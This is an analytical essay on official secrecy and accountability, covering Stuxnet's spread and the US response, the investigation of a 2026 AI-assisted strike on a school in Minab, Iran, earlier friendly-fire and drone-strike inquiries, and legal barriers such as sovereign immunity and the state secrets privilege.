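ABC News' *When Stuxnet Hit the Homeland* describes the team's visit to an American factory, drawing on a DHS report published in June 2012. The worm was on all of the factory's engineering workstations and several other machines connected to its control network. The team helped find and clean the infected computers. DHS said the worm had not affected the factory's operations and declined to identify the company. The team made only 17 such visits for all types of attack between 2009 and 2011, and it could go only where a company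 invited it. If about 50 infected American computers had the Siemens software, some of their owners probably dealt with the worm alone.

Stuxnet used four flaws in Windows that Microsoft had not yet fixed. The worm's makers knew about all four and could have told Microsoft before anyone else did. According to Symantec's timeline, the Belarusian company reported one in June, and Symantec identified the other three. Microsoft fixed the first on August 2, more than six weeks after the report, and the second on September 14. Nothing public suggests that any US agency told Microsoft about these flaws.

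Others also knew about two of the flaws Stuxnet used. Another piece of malware had used one by November 2008, and a security magazine published details of the other in April 2009. Whoever kept these flaws for use against Iran also left everyone else's computers exposed to people who had already found the flaws.

### The complaint about the advisories

Private experts thought the government was telling them too little. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet worm*, published that fall, collected their complaints. Dale Peterson, who ran a security firm, called ICS-CERT's work "a delayed clipping service" and said its bulletins "were missing key data or late". Joel Langill, who worked on control systems in the oil and gas industry, said the bulletins covered prevention but gave little help to companies that already had the worm.

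Stuxnet did its damage through controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery directly. Symantec explained on August 6 that the worm could alter controllers and hide the changes. ICS-CERT didn't address this until September 15, 40 days later and two days after Ralph Langner, a German researcher, had published his own findings. During those 40 days, a factory that relied on the official bulletins could have cleaned its office computers without knowing that it should also check its controllers.

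McGurk replied that the team had concentrated on timely public alerts and left out details that didn't help protect American infrastructure. He denied that an incomplete alert meant the team had deliberately withheld information. But he said it was sometimes better to work directly with an industry, and that some of what the government knew was "not something we are going to put publicly on a public website".

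This is a reasonable policy if the right people get the details privately, and some did. Mark Weatherford, security chief of the organization that oversees the North American power grid's reliability, praised the government for helping to alert about 2,000 electricity generators. The chemical industry may have been less well informed. Patrick Coyle, a retired chemical engineer who wrote about security, said the government "hasn't reached these guys".

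### Whether the responders knew its origin

The public evidence on this is thin and mostly secondhand. At the Senate hearing, Joseph Lieberman, the committee's chairman, asked McGurk whether a nation was behind Stuxnet. McGurk answered that nothing in the code pointed to a particular origin, and that some criminals made enough money to buy this kind of capability. When Lieberman asked whether Iran was the target, McGurk said that attribution and intent were matters for other agencies. He told Pradhan much the same about the code a little over seven years later. His answers could be accurate whether or not anyone had told him who wrote the worm.

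An NPR report on the worm's first anniversary, carried by the public radio station WHQR, quoted a former intelligence official who thought such a weapon would be so secret that "the people at DHS wouldn't even know about it". The official was guessing about how the system usually works. Greg Schaffer, a senior DHS official, told NPR that his department got help from the agencies that carry out attacks, but that those agencies decided whether to share their work. "That is not something that we worry about," he said.

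The most direct claim came from Alex Gibney, director of the 2016 documentary *Zero Days*, who told Carey (2016) in *Alex Gibney on 'Zero Days'* that DHS had asked the NSA about Stuxnet and that the NSA gave it no clue. His film relied heavily on anonymous officials, and an actress delivered their combined testimony as if it came from one person. The Forward's *Cyber Warfare Is Real* criticized the film for this device and for including no one who disagreed with Gibney. Aitel, by contrast, wrote without offering evidence that Zetter's sources at US-CERT, another DHS team, had lied to her about Stuxnet.

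The responders probably didn't know about their government's role in Stuxnet. Secret programs normally inform only the people needed to run them, and nobody has produced a document or a named witness showing that DHS was included. Keeping the department ignorant would also have been convenient, because McGurk could then testify sincerely. But the officials deciding whom to warn would not have known what the worm was designed to do, which was the most useful information about it.

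### Ignorance, instruction or caution

There are at least three possible reasons the advisories gave so little detail. The team may not have understood the worm, someone may have told the team to withhold information, or the team may have followed its usual practice for sensitive material.

Lack of understanding could explain some of the delay in July and August. Scott Borg, the director of an independent research center, told The Christian Science Monitor that private researchers were faster because they could cut corners. Lack of understanding is a weaker explanation for the later advisories. In October, Langner pointed out that ICS-CERT had described a test without any controller attached, which couldn't have shown what the worm did. He concluded that the team either didn't understand Stuxnet or understood it and wouldn't say. McGurk's testimony a month later that the laboratory had used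 actual control equipment favors the second possibility. The team's director, Marty Edwards, said the same in International Business Times' *Idaho laboratory analyzed Stuxnet computer virus*. A former senior official told the Monitor that the government's researchers had understood the worm "before anybody else". Since neither McGurk nor Edwards gave a date for the tests, the team could still have been behind in August.

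The idea that the team was told to keep quiet came from a private security expert who worked with the government and asked the Monitor not to name him. He suspected that officials knew Iran was the target and didn't want to publish a guide to fixing Iran's computers. The missing information about controllers would have been useful to Iran, but Symantec had begun publishing it by early August, so an order to withhold it would soon have protected nothing. Nobody has shown that there was such an order, and the team could have obeyed one without learning the reason for it.

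Ordinary caution is the explanation for the advisories that requires the fewest assumptions. McGurk openly said that the team kept some details off its website, and Edwards said the team gave its findings to industries with "a need to know". Borg suggested that officials might also have given Siemens the details and let it help its own customers, to protect a valued relationship. A team with these habits would probably have written similar advisories about a Russian or Chinese worm.

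The published evidence gives some reason to doubt that the team simply failed to understand Stuxnet, at least by the fall. It can't show whether the team was being cautious or following an instruction, because both would produce the same advisories. Outsiders could learn more by comparing these advisories with the team's advisories on attacks that nobody attributes to the United States. If those were just as slow and vague, caution would be the better explanation. Someone with clearance would have to read what DHS and the intelligence agencies wrote to each other in the summer of 2010 to settle the question.

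### Why the damage outside Iran stayed small

Stuxnet seems to have done no physical damage outside Iran. Its harmful part, the payload, acted only when it found the arrangement of industrial equipment it was built to target. On other computers the worm copied itself and did little else, so the American factory could keep working even though every engineering workstation was infected. WannaCry, by contrast, locked files wherever it could.

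This is good evidence that careful design can limit harm even after a weapon spreads beyond its target. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because it relies on companies noticing and reporting damage, and Siemens wasn't sure its customers would report even an infection. The protection also depended on the target being unusual, since a weapon aimed at a common type of pump could damage matching equipment all over the world. Stuxnet's makers could also check its fixed conditions against real equipment before they released it, which is harder to do with an AI model that recognizes its targets by resemblance.

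The worm included some limits on how often it copied itself, but it still spread from the five organizations to more than 155 countries, and its makers evidently couldn't recall it. Symantec thought they might have accepted this "collateral damage" to reach computers that weren't connected to the internet. Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the NSA, wrote that using Stuxnet would have fitted American policy but not earlier American methods, which avoided operations likely to harm bystanders. Roel Schouwenberg, a researcher at the security company Kaspersky, told ABC News that things could have gone "very wrong" in American factories.

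Careful targeting also did not stop other people from studying the code. McGurk warned the senators that attackers could remove the payload and substitute their own. Turner was less worried about a wave of imitations, because few groups had the resources to build something so complex. Michael Assante, a former security chief of the same power-grid organization, called the worm a "blueprint" for attacks on the United States, yet he also thought there was a strong argument that slowing an Iranian bomb was worth the risk. He may have been right, but if Sanger's account is correct, the people who made that judgment made it in secret, for companies in many countries that had no say and later had to clean their computers.

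### The leak inquiry

The publicly known investigation looked into who had talked to reporters. Its main suspect was James Cartwright, a retired Marine general who had been the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. By June 2013, the BBC was reporting that he was a "target" of the inquiry, in a story the CIA (2017) later released from its files.

The leak case then stalled. Common Dreams' *Prosecution Against Alleged Stuxnet Leaker Reportedly Stalls Over US Foreign Policy Considerations* (2015) relays a Washington Post report that officials feared a prosecution might harm relations with Israel or endanger a nuclear deal with Iran. Presumably they worried that a trial would force the government to confirm the operation in court, which it had refused to do anywhere else. That refusal therefore made even the secrecy rules harder to enforce.

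In 2016 Cartwright pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI during the inquiry by denying that he was the source of the leaks, according to Motherboard. The plea did not cover the leak itself. He was due to be sentenced on January 17, 2017, but Obama pardoned him that day, International Business Times UK reported.

There is no known public review of how Stuxnet spread. Sanger's account of Obama and Biden arguing over the error suggests that the White House discussed it privately, but the government has published nothing about who made the mistake or what changed afterwards. The public still learns about this kind of sabotage mostly from outsiders. *Researchers find malware* (Fountain, 2026) reported in June that security researchers had recently found another cyberweapon, which corrupted mathematical calculations and, like Stuxnet, was probably meant to slow Iran's nuclear program.

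The Senate hearing of November 2010 was probably the closest thing to a public inquiry. It lasted 75 minutes, and Lieberman had to rush the end because the senators had votes. The witnesses came from DHS, Symantec, a chemical company and a professional standards board, and none came from the agencies that carry out cyberattacks. DHS could still have published a review of its own response without saying who made the worm. It could have reported how many American plants were infected, when the Idaho laboratory first understood the threat to controllers, and which companies received the details omitted from the public advisories.

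## Investigating AI-assisted strikes in secret

No government had to admit sending Stuxnet, which left infected computers and broken centrifuges. But a missile that hits the wrong building leaves bodies, wreckage and often video, so the military can rarely stay silent for long about whether something happened, and it has standard procedures for finding out why. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a strike destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was using AI to help choose its targets. O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) reported on November 26 that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

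### How the military investigates a strike

After a strike, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment, which normally has three stages. Cohen explains in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that the first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. In the last stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Their assessment can serve as evidence, but it doesn't decide who was at fault.

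A commander orders the investigation of an AI-assisted strike, usually on the model of Army Regulation 15-6. Under that regulation, the commander appoints an investigating officer senior to the people under investigation. The officer interviews witnesses, collects documents and writes findings and recommendations. After a legal review, the report goes back to the commander, who can accept, reject or change its conclusions.

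This arrangement makes sense for running an army, because the commander needs to know what went wrong and has the authority to fix it. It works less well when the report criticizes the commander's own decisions or when people outside the military are waiting for it.

Much of the investigation file is usually secret because target folders, surveillance images and rules of engagement fit easily into the classification categories for military operations and intelligence. The command may publish an unclassified summary or a copy with passages blacked out. If it publishes nothing, reporters can request the records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the military refuses. There seems to be no general deadline for releasing the findings.

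### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood in the same walled compound as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and its building had once belonged to the base. According to a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and the school had its own entrances by early 2016. Girls and boys studied there in separate rooms, though news reports often call it a girls' school.

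The fullest account of the morning of the strike is Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40. When the news reached the school, staff started phoning parents and asking them to collect their children. One father picked up his 10-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, but reporters could not establish how many weapons hit the school itself.

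Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, although some Western reports cite the same media as saying that 168 children and 14 adults died. O'Connor puts the toll at 156, including 120 children. Airwars, a London group that tracks recent conflicts, spent months identifying victims from public material. It named 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. This is probably the most reliable count because it identifies victims by name, but Iran had shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out.

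President Trump told reporters on March 7 that the strike was "done by Iran", according to ProPublica. The next day, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking beside the school. The United States was the only country in the war that had Tomahawks (Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe, 2026, *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school*). KTNV reported that Trump later said he wasn't certain who was to blame and would accept the Pentagon's findings. But in late June he said, "I don't think it was us."

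The military had much better information than these statements suggest. Cohen's sources said the first two stages of the damage assessment were complete within a week of the strike, and that the results indicated the United States was responsible. By March 11, officials were telling reporters that the preliminary findings of the Pentagon's investigation also indicated US responsibility. As of early July, the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

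### AI in the bombing campaign

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, by the White House's count, US forces went from 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours to more than 13,000 in 38 days. According to Just Security, the first day's figure was ten times what the military could process before Maven, its main AI targeting system.

The opening strikes used target lists that the military had prepared in advance, according to a July letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026). Critics reasonably ask how carefully anyone could have checked a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds. Because the lists already existed, though, the pace on February 28 doesn't show how long anyone had to examine the school. The time reviewers spent on that entry before the war matters more, and the Pentagon has not made it public.

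Accounts of what the AI did also differ. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Maven used Anthropic's Claude and other tools to generate targets, rank them and help match weapons to them. The New York Times (2026) described a smaller role, in which Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The government later disclosed in a court brief that it had also used xAI's Grok in Maven against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*. Outsiders don't know which model, if any, processed the Minab site.

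Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign. In March he said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement reported by Newswav. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen". He said he did not know what role Claude had played, because the company had no access to that information, but he thought the military had followed the principle that a human makes the final decision.

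The Next Web objected that Amodei could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. The objection seems right, although Amodei may have been relying on general assurances like Cooper's. Even if a person did approve the strike, approval is little evidence that the decision was good. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16 warned that human approval may not ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, has a similar worry: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

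### Old data, ignored warnings and trust in software

Nearly every explanation in the press starts with outdated data. A letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) summarizes reports that an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the database used to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times suggested this was because the DIA had long given Iran's navy a lower priority than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea.

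In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had also bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which retold the story, the alerts were built into the targeting platform, and analysts had been unable to update everything before the strikes began. Sources said the commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets. If so, the warning feature worked and people overrode it. However, the published accounts describe only warnings about the age of the information, not an alert that identified the building as a school.

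The evidence that AI contributed is weaker. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported in September that Pentagon investigators had found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting was one of the causes. O'Connor also lists over-reliance on AI among the explanations in press reports that cite US officials. But the former officials cited in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the opposite view in March. According to Military Times, they blamed stale data that people had curated and fed into the Maven Smart System. Palantir, which built Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.

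Palantir could be right that its software had no fault, and the investigators could also be right that people relied on it too much. Software can pass on a wrong entry without malfunctioning, and a reviewer may trust the entry more because it appears in an approved system.

It's also possible that the military used too little AI. Semafor reported that human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a check with image analysis software, which compares satellite pictures for changes. The software might well have detected the new walls and entrance. It is unclear whether anyone requested the check.

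Others blame policy. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian harm, told the Associated Press that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to a civilian protection office had stopped its work on updating the Pentagon's no-strike lists, which cover protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Bryant said it was well known that the lists were out of date. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

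The most likely explanation is a data error that people had several chances to catch. However, the evidence for this comes mostly from unnamed sources, some of whom may have wanted to protect a tool, a colleague or their own agency.

### An inquiry under the command's control

Cooper ordered the investigation, and the Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside CENTCOM, whom it has not named. The general submitted a report in April. CENTCOM, which had carried out the strike, was still reviewing the report in early July and so controlled the findings.

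By then, the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for the full intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented and suspected a political motive. A year earlier, a DIA review of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had undermined Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, and the agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. But a US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was supposed to replace the DIA's review, and that the delay after April occurred because investigators had to trace failures that went back years and involved several layers of the organization.

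The official's explanation for the delay is plausible, given the 2019 note and the later reviews, but it doesn't explain why CENTCOM reportedly let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned in interviews. According to Cohen's sources, this information could have helped commanders still launching strikes against Iran avoid similar mistakes. Those commanders presumably had clearances, so withholding the information from them did little to protect it from Iran.

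On March 10, a White House spokesperson said that the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. By June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released it. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings again on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Some two dozen Democratic senators asked Hegseth and Cooper for an unclassified account of what had gone wrong. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also expected a full report.

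Hegseth said he would release the report "when the appropriate time is right". Trump said in July that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but he doubted there could ever be "a conclusive report".

The war is a good reason to withhold details of how the United States chooses targets, but it is not a good reason to refuse to confirm that an American missile hit the school, because Iran has been saying so since February.

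### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Pentagon has published findings about automated weapons before. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado jet in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Patriot applied fixed rules to radar tracks to classify objects, rather than learning from data as modern AI does. Patriot crews could let the system fire automatically or approve each launch.

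Britain's defense ministry published a summary of its own inquiry in 2004. Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The jet's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review in January 2005. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that the batteries received too little information from the rest of the air defense network. It also criticized the Army for operating Patriot in a largely automatic way suited to a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, so nearly everything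 in the sky was friendly. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

The board discussed automation in a few public pages without revealing how to fool the radar. Its summary is also useful because it doesn't put all the blame on either the crew or the machine. Outsiders still could not check its conclusions against the radar records, and it appeared about 21 months after the second shootdown. The Minab report isn't especially late by that standard. But in the Patriot case, the Pentagon acknowledged early on that a Patriot had probably hit the Tornado, and the dead were servicemen whose governments wanted to know what had happened.

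### The Kabul drone strike of 2021

On August 29, 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organization, and nine of his relatives. Seven of the dead were children. The military had followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours and mistaken him for a terrorist with a bomb. General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, called it a "righteous strike". The New York Times then published evidence that Ahmadi was innocent, and on September 17 the Pentagon admitted that the strike was a mistake.

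Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who had no role in the operation, reviewed the strike for the defense secretary. In November he told reporters that he had found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law. Surveillance video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, although he said the child was easy to miss. His report remained classified, and in December the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone.

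The New York Times sued for records and obtained the drone footage in January 2022 and, a year later, 66 partly redacted pages of CENTCOM's investigation. According to these pages, analysts reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike and concluded within about three hours that at least three children were dead. Officials nevertheless defended the operation over the following days.

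No public evidence suggests that AI chose the target in Kabul. The case is useful because the people who made the error were watching video that survived, so the investigator, Said, could see roughly what they had seen and ask how they had interpreted it. The Pentagon gave the public a general explanation within about ten weeks but kept the report secret. Nearly nine months after the Minab strike, it had not done as much.

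### The records needed to assign a cause

The three cases suggest which records an investigator needs to tell a model error from a data error or a human error. The table lists the most important ones and how much the public knows about each in the Minab case.

| Record | What it would help establish | What is known about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including database entries, images and analysts' notes | Whether the information was already wrong | Press reports and senators describe an outdated entry and the 2019 note |
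| Model and software version | Whether investigators can reproduce the output | Reports name Claude and Grok, but no version is public |
| Output and confidence shown | Whether the system made a doubtful target look certain | It is unclear whether a model assessed the school at all |
| Warnings and responses to them | Whether people overrode a correct alert | CNN's sources describe alerts, but no log is public |
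| Time for review | Whether a reviewer had a fair chance to notice the school | Reviewers normally looked at targets 24 to 48 hours before, but the time spent on this one is not public |
| Approval | Who accepted the target, and on what information | Investigators interviewed service members, but no names are public |

An investigator would probably start with the inputs. If the database listed the school as a naval building and Maven repeated that label, the immediate cause was a data error. If the database was correct and the model still labeled the school as military, the model made the error. If the screen showed low confidence or a warning and an officer approved the strike anyway, the error was the officer's. But if the officer had only a few seconds to decide, blaming them would be harsh, and the investigator would need to find out who had set that pace.

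A strike often has more than one cause. In the Tornado case, the identification signal was missing, the software misclassified the jet and the crew decided to fire. For Minab, investigators could rerun the target selection with the 2019 note included. If the school was no longer on the target list, the missing note would largely explain the strike. If the school was still listed, something else in the software or the review had also failed.

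Few people outside CENTCOM seem able to see these records. The DIA holds some of the underlying intelligence, but by early July nobody had asked it for a full review. Anthropic couldn't see how the military had used Claude. In March, the leaders of the House defense committee didn't know how the military was using AI in Iran, according to NOTUS, and in July Congress was still asking for the report. The research group Forensic Architecture identified a Tomahawk from public videos, its assistant research director told Democracy Now!, but the videos can't show why someone put the school on a target list.

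The model records may also be the easiest to lose. The 2019 note has survived for seven years, and investigators can interview an officer again, but the military may have updated or replaced the models in Maven since February. Nothing public indicates whether anyone saved the version running on the day of the strike. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". If nobody saved the model and its inputs, even an investigator with full access may be unable to check what it produced.

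## Courts, immunity and compensation

A lawsuit could, in principle, force the Pentagon to produce the records it has kept from the public since Minab. Courts routinely order defendants to hand over documents, answer questions under oath and, if they lose, pay compensation. But a person injured by a classified American program first has to get past several legal barriers, most of which would stop the claim even if every document were public.

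### Suing the government

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The usual justification is that elected officials, not judges, should decide how to spend public money. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. It lets people seek damages for the negligence of federal employees, roughly as if the government were a private employer in the state where the accident happened. The injured person must first file a claim with the responsible agency, normally within two years. This works reasonably well when an Army truck hits a pedestrian, but the victim of a secret program may not know which agency to file with.

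Under one of the Act's exceptions, the government keeps its immunity when an official exercised a "discretionary function", meaning a judgment based on policy, even if the judgment was careless. This exception is meant to stop people from using accident claims to challenge government policy in court. To overcome it, a claimant usually has to show that a specific rule left the official no choice, so vague rules protect the government. A claimant might have been able to cite the concrete steps in the AI framework that President Trump revoked in June 2026, but it is hard to prove that an officer broke a duty to use "appropriate levels of human judgment".

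Another exception covers claims arising from the military's combatant activities in time of war, because Congress did not want courts second-guessing decisions made in battle. Courts have applied it even without a declared war. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Relatives sued the government and the companies that had built the ship's partly automated air defense system, Aegis, but a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in 1992. To avoid this exception, a claimant must show that the harm didn't come from combat, as when a weapon misfires during a test.

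The Act also excludes harm that happens in a foreign country, because Congress did not want foreign law to determine what the United States owed. Claimants used to argue that their injury began with a bad decision made in America. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2004 and held that the exclusion depends on where the injury happened.

In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that American service members can't sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. The Court reasoned that they already receive disability and death benefits, and it later added that lawsuits against superiors would damage discipline. Congress has since let them file claims with the Pentagon for malpractice in military hospitals. A soldier hurt by a faulty AI system would get benefits but no damages, and no judge would order anyone to explain the fault.

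### Suing the contractor

A victim who can't sue the government may try suing the company that built the system. In the leading case, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. The Court ruled that a contractor has a defense if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of the equipment's dangers. Without this defense, juries could hold companies liable for design choices that the government was immune for making.

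The Supreme Court clarified the limits of that protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, set off a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had stopped to question him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. He sued Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber. The lower courts dismissed the case because Fluor was working under military command in a war zone, but the Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three. A contractor is protected when the government told it to do the thing that caused the harm, but the Army had found that Fluor broke its instructions.

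Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that defense companies would reconsider how they price the risk of being sued. Claimants can now proceed by showing that the company's actions differed from what the government wanted.

AI companies may have weaker protection from lawsuits than helicopter makers. The Court noted that the *Boyle* defense generally doesn't cover a "stock model" or a defect that the government's specifications didn't address. Its example was an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling power and leaves the construction to the manufacturer. A commercial language model running on a classified network seems closer to the air conditioner than to the helicopter, because the military didn't specify how to train it. Software built to the Pentagon's own requirements, like parts of Maven, is probably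 better protected. The Court also left room for a defense where a suit really challenges the military's own decision, and the decision to fire a missile is a very clear example.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, worried that Fluor, which planned to blame the military, might demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders about wartime decisions at trial. A company accused of supplying a bad targeting model might do the same.

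### Injuries that nobody will confirm

Every claimant in federal court also needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. This requirement limits courts to real disputes. A person with a fractured skull can easily meet it, but someone who suspects that a secret system has marked them as a threat may not be able to.

Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whom the SKYNET program wrongly flagged as a member of al-Qaeda, sued the US government in 2017 with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who said he had narrowly escaped five airstrikes in Syria. They wanted their names removed from any American list of people to kill. A judge dismissed Zaidan's claim for lack of standing in 2018 because leaked documents showed that the government had labeled him a terrorist, but not that it had put him on such a list. The judge let Kareem's claim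 proceed but dismissed it in 2019 after the government invoked the state secrets privilege. An appeals court later held that Kareem also lacked standing because he hadn't plausibly shown that the strikes were American or aimed at him, though only the government could have supplied the missing evidence.

### United States v. Reynolds

The modern state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence on security grounds, grew out of an accident investigation. Judge Aldisert (2005) recounted the history in *Herring v. United States*. On October 6, 1948, an Air Force B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued under the Tort Claims Act and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements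 of the three surviving crew members.

The Air Force first replied that its regulations kept such reports confidential. When the judge rejected this argument, Thomas Finletter, the Secretary of the Air Force, signed a formal claim of privilege. He said that the plane had been on a confidential mission with confidential equipment, and that disclosing "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance" would be against the public interest. The Air Force offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything that wasn't classified.

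The judge ordered the government to show him the report privately so that he could decide whether it contained secrets. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as proved and awarded the widows $225,000. The appeals court agreed. One of its judges, Albert Maris, warned that it would be "but a small step" from the government's claim to withholding records because they were embarrassing.

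In 1953 the Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that if the circumstances show a reasonable danger that a document would expose military secrets, a judge should not insist on seeing it, even in private. The flight was testing secret equipment, which was enough to show that danger, and the widows had not yet accepted the offer to question the survivors. They apparently did so afterwards, and then settled for $170,000.

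The report became public in the 1990s. Judith Palya Loether, whose father was one of the engineers, found it through an internet search in 2000. *Brief for Professor Barry Siegel as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, a journalist's 2021 Supreme Court filing, lists the report's findings. The engine had no heat shields, which led to the fire. The crew, who had not flown together regularly, ignored technical orders and shut down a working engine by mistake. Nobody had briefed the civilians on emergency procedures. The report contained little about the secret equipment. One recommendation was that the Air Force not send copies of its accident reports to civilian agencies.

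The families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case in 2003, and it refused. They then sued for fraud upon the court, seeking more than $1 million. Aldisert's panel required them to show that an officer of the court had committed an intentional fraud, that it was aimed at the court itself, and that it deceived the court. The families lost because the judges found that Finletter's statement could be read as true. "Its operation" could mean the bomber's operation, which the report did describe. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

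### Whether the claim hid negligence

Siegel's best evidence is that the Air Force downgraded the report from "secret" to "restricted", a label for official use and "administrative privacy", on September 14, 1950, a week before the first judge ruled on the privilege. None of the three courts that considered the claim learned of this. The workings of the B-29 weren't much of a secret either, since the head of the Air Force had said publicly in 1947 that the Soviet Union had its own version. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press concluded that the Air Force's sworn statements were false.

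The Justice Department's defense in *Herring v. United States* is stronger than this suggests. The report named an electronics project and said it needed a plane that could drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. It also described engine trouble and the planned repairs in some detail. A judge in 2005 could not easily know what a Soviet analyst would have found useful in 1950. The widows' own lawyers had read "its" as referring to the airplane. A plot to invent a new privilege is also unlikely, because the government devoted only a few pages of its 1952 brief to military secrets. It did so because its main argument was that officials could withhold any document in the public interest.

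Finletter had apparently signed his claim before the downgrade, so the date doesn't prove that he lied. But the government then defended the claim for two and a half years without correcting it. The report may well have contained a few facts worth hiding from the Soviet Union, alongside a lot of ordinary negligence that the widows were entitled to know about. A judge reading it in private could have blacked out the squadron and the altitude and handed over the rest. The Supreme Court was wrong to let the government withhold the report even from a judge.

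### The privilege since 2022

To claim the state secrets privilege, the head of the department must consider the matter personally and lodge a formal claim. The court must then decide whether disclosure poses a reasonable danger to national security. The judge should examine the claim more closely the more the plaintiff needs the evidence. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the claim succeeds however great that need is.

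Trenga (2018) explains that a successful claim of the state secrets privilege usually ends a case, whatever its merits. In theory the case continues without the secret evidence, but one side usually can't prove its case or its defense without it. A separate, older rule bars some suits altogether because their subject is secret. *The State Secrets Privilege*, a Congressional Research Service report, traces this rule to *Totten v. United States*, an 1875 case about a spy. Courts have sometimes failed to distinguish the two rules. Khaled El-Masri alleged that the CIA kidnapped him and held him in Afghanistan for five months before realizing it had the wrong man. The courts dismissed his case in 2007 without deciding whether his allegations were true.

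The figures critics cite suggest that use of the privilege rose most in the late 1970s, although critics often claim it exploded after September 11, 2001. Siegel counts five uses in the 23 years after *Reynolds* and 62 in the next 24. Justice Neil Gorsuch cites at least 49 between 2001 and 2021, a slightly lower yearly rate. Different researchers made these counts, so they may not be comparable.

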